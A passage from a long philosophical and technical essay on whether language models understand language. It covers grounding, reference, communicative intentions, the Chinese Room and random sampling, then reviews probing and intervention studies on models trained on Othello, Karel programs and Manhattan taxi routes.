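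Harnad was criticising programs that manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules. He proposed connecting such symbols to sensory representations and thought neural networks might help make the connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that networks trained on text face the same difficulty, with vectors in place of symbols. Similar words tend to get nearby vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than a dictionary's characters, but each vector still seems related only to other vectors.

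They also think Harnad's solution fails, because sensory representations are representations too. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog does not explain what makes the image stand for dogs. They raise the same objection to linking the word to other words, a database of facts, or another speaker's interpretation of it. They therefore think the kind of grounding that matters is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing itself. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

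Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can solve it. Drawing on existing theories of representation, they say that an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carries that information. Human writing provides the information, since people write about things they have seen and done. Post-training can meet the second requirement. If developers reward a model for accurate answers, training may keep a state that carries information about Australian cities because it helps the model answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital.

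This argument is weaker where people do the rating. A person rewards an answer that seems accurate, so training could favour a state for carrying information about what raters believe rather than what is true. But raters' beliefs are often true, and where a program checks the answer against a calculation or a test, the result doesn't depend on what a rater believes. A reader's objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière's later post on the Brains Blog is harder to answer. The reader pointed out that engineers also select the internal states of an industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour. If grounding is that easy to get, it can't be enough for understanding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière had already said that it isn't enough. They claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them.

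#### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask about a model's words instead of its internal states. Suppose ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing about anybody. Now suppose Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads this sentence on a website and texts it to a friend. His claim is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. But to say something false about Peano, Luke must have referred to him, even though Luke knows almost nothing true about him.

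Externalists about reference, such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain this by the history of the word. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same inferences from "water". The word still referred to different liquids on the two planets, because people had used it for different liquids. The example also counts against the view that inferential roles inside a speaker's head are enough to fix reference.

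Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the complaint that language models receive only form. The words in a model's training text have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model can discover it. If a model belongs to a community of speakers as Luke does, its "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models do belong to one. They also imagine a man called Izzy, isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably say that he could refer to things outside the chamber.

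Izzy has a human brain, which may partly explain why we readily accept that his words refer to things. But the example shows that most people don't think contact through text alone rules out reference. So sceptics need another reason to exclude models, such as a lack of intentions or consciousness.

Externalism makes reference easy, so it does little to support the claim that machines understand. Luke refers to Peano but hardly understands who Peano was. Most people can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds that externalism leaves something underdescribed, even if it explains how a model's words connect with earlier human uses. An account of understanding that requires reference must therefore probably also require something else.

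A word's history doesn't depend on how a model selects it. "Peano" came into the training data from human writing, whether a model draws it at random or selects it because it has the highest score.

### Communicative intentions

According to Bender and Koller, understanding an utterance means working out what its speaker intends to communicate. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can be used to evoke. For example, a speaker who says "It's cold in here" may intend to inform someone about the temperature or to get a window closed.

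Listeners work out what a speaker means by combining what an expression conventionally means with what they know about the situation and the speaker. Bender and Koller borrow an example in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". A listener who knows the portraits will put a hand inside their coat, even though no dictionary gives the phrase that meaning. They argue that conventional meaning also relates language to something outside it, since one must be able to test whether a sentence is true of the world.

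From these definitions they argue as follows:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Training data that contain only form don't provide enough information to learn that relation.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning.

By "language model" they mean any system trained only to predict strings, in sequence or not, so the argument doesn't depend on sampling.

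#### The octopus on the cable

They support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

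Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply to similar messages that way. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help her, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would always expose a system trained only on form.

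When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often answered such questions plausibly, and changed the story so that A never notices the substitution. Better answers can't refute this version, because it relies on the intuition that a perfect impostor still wouldn't mean anything by its messages.

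Piantadosi and Hill respond that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, but may have others. They compare it to people who didn't know that water is H₂O, but to whom the word "water" still meant something. This reply is convincing if understanding comes in degrees. But someone who thinks that reference is essential to meaning will say that the octopus has learned how words relate to one another without understanding any of them.

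The decipherment of Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and Greece, suggests how much form can reveal. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 without any bilingual text, partly by analysing which signs occurred together and guessing that certain words were Cretan place names. A sceptic can point out that Ventris knew about Crete and had seen towns and sheep. He used patterns of form to connect the script with a world he already knew, which the octopus can't do. The disputed part of premise 3 is whether patterns alone could ever be enough, and the octopus story assumes an answer.

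Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run. They think it couldn't execute a program and give the right output, because the code doesn't include that information. But the files also contain unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could acquire some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Whether a network needs that help or can learn from the tests by itself is an empirical question.

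They also argue that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and infants who heard Mandarin from a person in the room learned to distinguish its sounds, while infants who heard recordings did not. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a network that trains on trillions of words, since it might learn in a way a child can't.

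#### Intentions behind the output

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are meaningless because their meaning would depend on intentions the model doesn't have. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false. If so, her intention helps determine what she said, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, arguing that any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages and that only a speaker's attitudes tie it to one of them.

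The intentions they require are modest, and a child can have them without knowing the word "intention". It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal, distinct from her concept of the sports equipment, and that a thought containing the animal concept explains why she speaks.

They give several reasons for denying that language models have even this. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and the token "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can be trained on protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in the network identifies its numbers as standing for language. A language model is trained to predict tokens, so any intentions it had would be intentions to predict.

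The argument about "bat" applies only to the vector that the token has when it enters the network. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model's representations of tokens as depending on context. "Bat" can therefore have different activations after "The cricketer picked up his" and "Hanging from the roof of the cave was a". The single starting vector doesn't rule out that such an activation plays the part that Sita's concept plays for her, but whether it does needs investigation. One objection to the argument about brain scans is that it would apply equally to people, who understand what they hear even though no label on a nerve signal identifies it as coming from a conversation.

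Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, and warn against demanding more from a model than from a child. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. To refer to what other people refer to with a word, one has to intend to use it as they do, as well as get it from them.

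One could try to do without the intention. Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that a name in a system's output denotes the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", and the main source of that information might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. If the model told a different Muhammad his credit score, the name would then refer to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that assigns each name a single fixed source, but a theory that took account of the conversation in which the name appears could avoid it.

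Another reply compares a language model to a photocopier, which intends nothing but can still produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful, but say it inherits its meaning from Carson's intentions because the machine preserves her text. Language models produce sentences that nobody has written before, so it is less clear whose intentions could give those sentences meaning.

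The photocopier shows that a machine can produce meaningful text without understanding it, and the woman whose colleague chose the words with a die understood a text that nobody intended to communicate. So even a conclusive argument that a model's outputs are meaningful, or that they are meaningless, would leave open whether the model understands the words it receives. Bender and Koller's account bears on that question more directly, because it describes something readers do, which is work out what other people intend.

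### Images and the results of actions

The first premise of Bender and Koller's 2020 argument was that training data contain only form. They acknowledged that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also exempted systems trained on tasks that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

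Many current models fall outside the argument because they learn from more than form. Developers train them on images paired with descriptions, whereas the imagined model's photographs were separate from its text. When reinforcement learning rewards code that passes its tests, the model's parameters come to depend on what programs do as well as how they look. People's ratings of whole answers also carry some information about what people wanted when they asked. None of this shows that a model has learned to recover communicative intentions, but we can no longer conclude that it hasn't on the grounds that it saw only form.

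A sceptic can reply that an image is only another array of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree. They imagine a future implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn to associate the sound of the word "football" with the sight of a ball and the movements of kicking. But it would learn this from recordings of other people's lives, so it would have no more direct access to footballs than a model trained on text. They conclude that text and sensory recordings differ in how much information they carry about the world, but not in whether they give direct access to it.

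Coelho Mollo and Millière see a bigger change in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, and the robot's bodily states and actions together. They think that attaching a robot arm to a finished language model doesn't give its words new reference, but that training can make a difference if it keeps internal states because they help the robot change the world as intended, for example by getting a cup onto a shelf.

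Training a model on images or actions can change how well the argument from form applies to it, even if the model still produces text by sampling tokens in the usual way.

### Consciousness and the Chinese Room

A map of Paris is about Paris because people made it and use it as a map. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being *about* something. A thought about Paris seems to have original intentionality, because it is about the city without anyone having to interpret it. On the most demanding account, a system understands a sentence only if its own states have original intentionality. Some people add that those states must be conscious.

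John Searle gave the best-known argument that no computer could meet this standard just by running a program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "just so many meaningless squiggles" to him. He identifies them only by shape, and the rules tell him which ones to hand back in response to those he receives. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

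The argument has three premises:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program isn't enough to understand Chinese.

Searle later generalized the argument. Programs consist of formal operations on symbols, while minds have contents, meaning that their thoughts are about things. Formal operations are not enough by themselves to produce contents, so programs are not enough to produce minds. The room supports the claim about formal operations, the premise his opponents dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles.

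#### The systems reply

Most people accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply argue that the whole system, including the man, the rules and the paper, might understand it, and so they deny premise 1. The man is only one part of that system, like a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports, he argued that the system would then be just a part of the man, so if the man didn't understand Chinese, neither could the system. He also thought it ridiculous that a man who didn't understand Chinese could understand it together with bits of paper. He warned that the reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since one can describe even a stomach as processing information.

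But a part of a person can do things that the person can't. A woman's immune system can distinguish two viruses that she has never heard of. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's memorised routine similarly understands Chinese, although the English-speaking man has no access to what it understands. This idea is strange, and nothing in the story shows that it is true, but Searle's argument works only if it is false. His warning about stomachs is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that processing information is enough for a mind, but not to someone who requires a particular, complicated kind of processing.

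#### The robot reply

According to the robot reply, the man doesn't understand because nothing connects his symbols with what they stand for. Putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs could connect the character for "hamburger" with hamburgers. The reply is close to the view that understanding requires reference, and to the hopes people have for training models on images and actions.

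Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough without causal relations to the world. He then put the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know that. To him they are still only shapes, and he still understands no Chinese.

His second answer has the same weakness as the original story. It shows that the man inside wouldn't understand, but the reply was about the robot. The first answer is stronger, but it shifts the dispute from whether a language model connected to the world could understand to whether the program alone would deserve the credit for understanding.

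Searle's conclusion is also weaker than people often take it to be. He argued that running a program isn't *enough* for understanding, which leaves open whether a system that runs one can understand. He thought that brains understand because of their particular causal powers, and that other machines could understand if they had equivalent powers. To conclude that a language model can't understand, a sceptic has to add that computer chips lack such powers, which the Chinese room argument doesn't show.

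The Chinese room doesn't settle anything about consciousness. If understanding has to be conscious, then whether a language model understands depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* takes the view that understanding language doesn't require consciousness. People do often follow a conversation without any noticeable experience of understanding each word, but they are conscious at the time, so this doesn't show that something with no experience at all could do the same.

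In Searle's Chinese room, the rules determine every answer the man gives. If the rule book instead listed several suitable answers and he rolled a die to choose one, he would understand Chinese no better or worse than before.

### The same network without the draw

Setting an ordinary chatbot's temperature to zero removes the random draw but doesn't change the network. For each account of understanding, the table lists what might keep the model from understanding and whether removing the draw affects that obstacle.

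| What understanding requires | What might exclude a language model | Effect of removing the draw |
|---|---|---|
| An ability to use and explain words | Too many mistakes, or no part in human activities | Some answers change |
| States with the right inferential roles | The wrong relations between its states, or no perception or action | None on the states computed from a given text |
| Reference | No suitable causal history | None |
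| Communicative intentions | Training only on form, or no states that work as intentions | None on the training or the network |
| Original intentionality or consciousness | Being only a program, or having no experiences | None on Searle's argument, and none known on consciousness |

Random sampling makes some difference to the ability account, because that account depends on performance. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right answer, sampling will produce a mistake about once in twenty attempts, and taking the most probable token will never produce one. If it assigns 0.45 to the right answer and 0.55 to a wrong one, sampling will be right almost half the time, while taking the most probable token will always be wrong. At a very high temperature, the output turns into gibberish, and the system as a whole loses the ability to use words. A sceptic could fairly say that such a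 system doesn't understand on this account, but the objection would be to a bad setting, which an operator can correct without changing the network.

A sceptic has a stronger case about communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the temperature setting as one of their reasons for denying that models have any. When Sita tells someone the way to the university, she may choose freely among several phrases, but all of them express what she believes. A model draws from tokens that need not share a meaning, so it can give incompatible answers to the same question on different occasions.

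Suppose someone asks a model whether 3,599 is prime (it isn't, because it equals 59 times 61), and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. If the draw produces "No", the model may go on to explain why the number isn't prime, and if it produces "Yes", the model may defend that answer instead. No earlier intention seems to explain which word came out. In a case like this, the draw does break the link between the network's state and what the system asserts.

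But setting the temperature to zero wouldn't restore an intention. The model would answer "Yes" every time, though its network would compute the same activations and the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as before. Someone who thinks this state wasn't an intention to say "Yes" before has no reason to think it is one now. The problem is that the network was undecided, and sampling makes little difference when the network gives one answer a probability of 0.999.

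An intention can still form after a random choice. If a man tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee and then orders tea, he intends to order it. Once a model has sampled "No", the word is part of its input, and everything it computes afterwards can depend on it. Whether any of that amounts to an intention to defend the answer depends on the network's internal states.

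## Evidence from small models trained on games and programs

It is hard to check whether a language model that continues a newspaper article represents the right facts, because nobody can list everything the article is about. Board games make this easier, because the moves so far determine the position of every piece, and a short program can compute it. Researchers can therefore train a small network only on lists of moves, which never show the board, and then look inside the network for a representation of the board. If they find one, and the network relies on it, the network's probabilities depend on more than surface statistics, even though it learned only to predict the next token.

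The network that learned modular addition had replaced stored answers with a general method, but its text, unlike the text of games, taxi routes and computer programs, did not describe a situation that changes from one token to the next.

### Reading and changing an activation

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are filled but not who holds them now.

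To test whether a network represents who holds a square, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a property from the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, then sums the products and a constant to get w·x + b. The sign of the result determines which of two answers the probe gives.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a probe for the square E6 had the weights w = (2, −1) and the constant b = −0.5. For the activation (1, 0.5), the result is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is positive, so the probe classifies E6 as held by the opponent. For (0.2, 0.9), the result is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, which is negative, so the probe classifies E6 as held by the player to move. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on many activations labelled with the right answers,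 without changing the network, and then test the probe on other games.

Researchers can also change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted, which is called an intervention. Subtracting 0.4 times w from the first activation gives (0.2, 0.9), which moves the probe's result from 1 to −1. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activation. If it uses the direction of w to keep track of E6, it should now favour the moves that would be legal if E6 belonged to the other player.

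A probe that gives the right answers is weak evidence without such a test, partly because the network might contain the information but never use it. Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers who count an internal state as a representation only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and its use explains why that behaviour succeeds.

The probe might also have learned the property itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, the control task. They were studying probes that read a word's part of speech, and for comparison they gave every word a random part of speech, so that "cup" might count as a verb and "pour" as a pronoun. A language model has no reason to represent invented labels, so a probe that learns them is mostly memorising which word has which label. If a probe scored 97% on the real parts of speech and 95% on the invented ones, its success would show very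 little about the network. Scores of 97% and 60% would be much better evidence. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

### A board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. They didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games played by people.

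The version trained on random games chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The version trained on human games did so about 5% of the time. To rule out memorization as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the quarter of all possible games that begin on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences it had never seen, this network's error rate was only 0.02%.

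They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which put a second layer of computation between the activation and the answer, got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network. This comparison is important because some information about the moves survives even random processing, and a probe can use it.

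Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed. When they did this in only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc because it could still use unaltered information, so they made the change in each of the last five layers. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed nine moves, for example, they took the network's top nine and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out.

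The average was 2.68 errors per board without an intervention and 0.12 with one. Each wrong move counts as two errors, an illegal move included and a legal move missed, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game could reach. On those boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is particularly good evidence because the network could not have stored what usually follows a position that had never occurred.

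Li and colleagues also used the interventions to find which squares affected a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on human games, as one would expect if it was predicting players who were trying to win.

Othello-GPT's probabilities depend on a record of who holds each square, not just on which tokens tend to occur together. When the researchers changed the record, the network's moves changed too. A sceptic can rightly point out that the record only summarises earlier tokens, since the network received nothing else. But the claim about surface statistics is still false of Othello-GPT, whether or not keeping such a record amounts to understanding the game.

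### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion about a year later in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They studied the same network, but their probes classified squares as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes then reached an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white.

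The two labellings carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so "mine" means black on those turns and white on the others. A non-linear probe can make this conversion, but a linear probe can't, because it would have to reverse its reading of one number depending on another. Some of the 2022 probes' success was therefore probably due to a conversion they had learned to make, which is the kind of problem that control tasks are meant to detect. The conclusion that the network represents the board still held, but in a simpler form.

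The new labels also suit the game. Because the rules are the same for both players, a network that represents squares as "mine" and "yours" can use the same computations on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues could now intervene by adding a single direction to the activations, as in the example with two numbers. When they gave a disc to the other player, the model averaged 0.10 errors per board, about as good as with the more complicated method. When they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the change.

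They also worked out part of how the network builds the board. A filled square in Othello never becomes empty again, so the network can identify the empty squares just by collecting the moves so far. It does this in the attention step of its first layer. Some attention heads (the separate comparisons that run in parallel within a layer) attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The activations also represent which discs the latest move has flipped.

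#### The same game in larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between about 3% and 6%. Training on human language first usually did not improve the results and often worsened them.

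Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They took two models' activations for the same games and looked for a linear map, roughly a rotation, that would turn one set into the other. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%. They concluded that the models had learned similar features of the board, and that this was stronger evidence than earlier studies had provided.

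That conclusion seems too strong. The similarity scores compare the models with one another, not with the true board. Two models could score as similar because both track something else, such as how far the game has gone. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those that learned from random games chose an illegal move about 25 to 40 percent of the time. The most similar pair, Bart and Mistral, each did so about a third of the time. Agreement between two models that often choose illegal moves can't show that either represents the board accurately. The study shows that many different networks can learn to play legally from lists of moves, but the interventions on Othello-GPT remain better evidence about how a network does it.

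### Shortcuts late in the game

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does not fully explain how it chooses its moves. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this at every stage of the game and found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common as the game went on. The board that the probes read also became less accurate near the end.

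They suggest that simpler rules may be enough at that stage. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A rule such as "an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is probably legal" would then give the right answer without using the rest of the board. This is close to what a sceptic would expect, which is a collection of local rules that each work in a limited range of positions.

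But the network still used the board in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their interventions after the thirtieth move, the average fell from 1.99 errors to 0.11. They suspect that the network contains several mechanisms for the same task, or that early layers compute a rough answer which later layers correct using the board. They didn't identify the simpler rules, so it's uncertain how much of the network's play depends on them.

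### The meaning of a program

Programs bear more directly than board games on the dispute about meaning, because a program's text has an exact meaning, which is what happens when a computer runs it. Bender and Koller thought a learner could get some of this meaning from unit tests only with special help from its developer. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a network needs that help.

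Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training text consisted of five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts never showed the grids in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer solely to predict the next token in 500,000 of these texts. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model succeeded 92.4% of the time in writing a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second.

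As the model wrote a program, probes predicted the robot's position and direction at that point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Early in training, the model repeated itself regardless of the grids it received. It then learned to write varied programs before it became good at writing correct ones. The probes became more accurate as the share of correct programs rose.

#### Did the probe learn the language?

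The model might have kept only a list of the commands it had written, and the probe might have learned what they meant. Ordinary control tasks can't test this, because random labels for the grids would destroy the structure of the program along with its meaning. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and activations the same, changed what the commands meant, and trained new probes to track the robot under the new meanings. If the activations contained only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

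The first alternative, called "flip", swaps left and right. In the second, called "adversarial", "turn right" means "move forward", "move forward" means "turn left", and the other commands change too. Suppose the robot faces north and the program reads "turn right, move forward". Normally the robot ends up one square east, facing east. Under flip, it ends up one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends up one square north, facing west.

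The scores below combine the accuracy for the robot's position, its direction and the obstacle, at the current step of the program.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes did best with the original meanings in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a list of commands. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two in the original language. The robot's direction therefore changes more often, which may have made the new probes' task harder regardless of what the activations contained.

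The flip comparison avoids this problem because it only mirrors the robot's path. The gap there is small, between about 2 and 6 points, but that would be expected even if the model does represent the robot's position, since a probe that can read the true position only has to mirror it to get the flipped one. The gap was largest for the linear probe, which can compute the least on its own, and that gap grew as the model learned to write correct programs. This suggests that the activations contain some of the programs' meaning. It doesn't show how much, because probes for the wrong meanings also scored well.

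Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be after commands that the model had not yet written. The best probe scored 77.3 when predicting two commands ahead, slightly better than the 75.6 from assuming that nothing would change. It scored 79.2 when predicting one command ahead, worse than the 83.9 from the same assumption. These results are only weak evidence that the model plans its program in advance.

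These experiments changed the meanings that the probes had to learn but left the model's activations alone, so they don't show that the model uses its record of the robot to choose the next command. The interventions on Othello-GPT do show that it uses its record of the board to choose the next move. But the experiments with the robot count against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner needs special help to get any meaning from examples of what programs do. Without such help, this model learned to write programs that did what the examples required.

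### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that networks learn a model of the world that their training text describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each text gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The models predicted a legal turn nearly every time and usually found the shortest route between two points.

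Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are poor evidence of an accurate map. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is almost never full. Two positions can allow the same next moves but different moves hundreds of turns later.

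They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other, so a model that tracks the taxi's location should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different corners, some continuation will be legal after only one of them, and the model should accept it only there.

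The models did badly on these tests. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that best fit each model's routes. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced the taxi to take detours, the models got much worse at finding their way. The researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

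#### What was wrong with the map

Vafa and colleagues had trained some of their models on shortest routes and another on random walks, in which the taxi wanders before it arrives. The random-walk model made the fewest illegal turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside these models. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they concluded that the random-walk model contains a good map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it.

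They found a direction in the model's activations for each of about 4,500 intersections. For 99.6% of the intersections they could test, they could read off the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They then ran 200 tests in which the taxi was one turn away from its destination. In each test, they changed the activation to represent the taxi at a different corner, from which a different turn would reach the destination. The model chose that turn in 93% of the tests. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of tests when they used the directions of random intersections.

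The streets were harder to recover. When Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi at an intersection and gave the model a direction of travel, the activation for the correct next intersection increased the most for about 77% of streets. A separate probe found the correct next intersection in 89% of cases. By these tests, the map is good but not perfect.

The model makes mistakes because it has to store thousands of intersections in activations of only 1,600 numbers, so the directions that represent them overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position is normally the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training but often happens in the tests. The signal for another intersection can then be stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. In a reconstructed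 map, a turn like this looks like a street that doesn't exist.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the true position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of detours on which the taxi reached its destination rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

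The models trained on shortest routes did not have such a map. The taxi's position could be read off reliably for only 13% to 17% of intersections, and the models almost never reached their destination after detours, so the 2024 conclusion still looks right for them. Yet they had learned from the same city with the same objective as the models that had a map, and they sampled their next turn in the same way. One plausible reason for the difference is that a taxi on the shortest route rarely takes an unusual turn, so a model can predict its path fairly well from the direction of its destination.

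Given this result, neither strange mistakes nor nearly perfect legal moves are enough to show whether a model has an accurate representation of its world. A model that makes strange mistakes may have one and use it unreliably.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing a model by how it learns something new. They reasoned that people who know how a system works can draw the right conclusions from a few examples, so a model that has learned how the system works should do the same.

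For Othello, the test works as follows. The researchers give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a small sample of labelled games. They then see how it labels other games. If φ(x) is the board after the list of moves x, and m(x) is the label that the model gives, two quantities matter:

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

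The score R is high if the model gives the same label to games that lead to the same board, and D is high if it tends to give different labels to games that lead to different boards. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every game the same label would have a perfect R but a D of zero.

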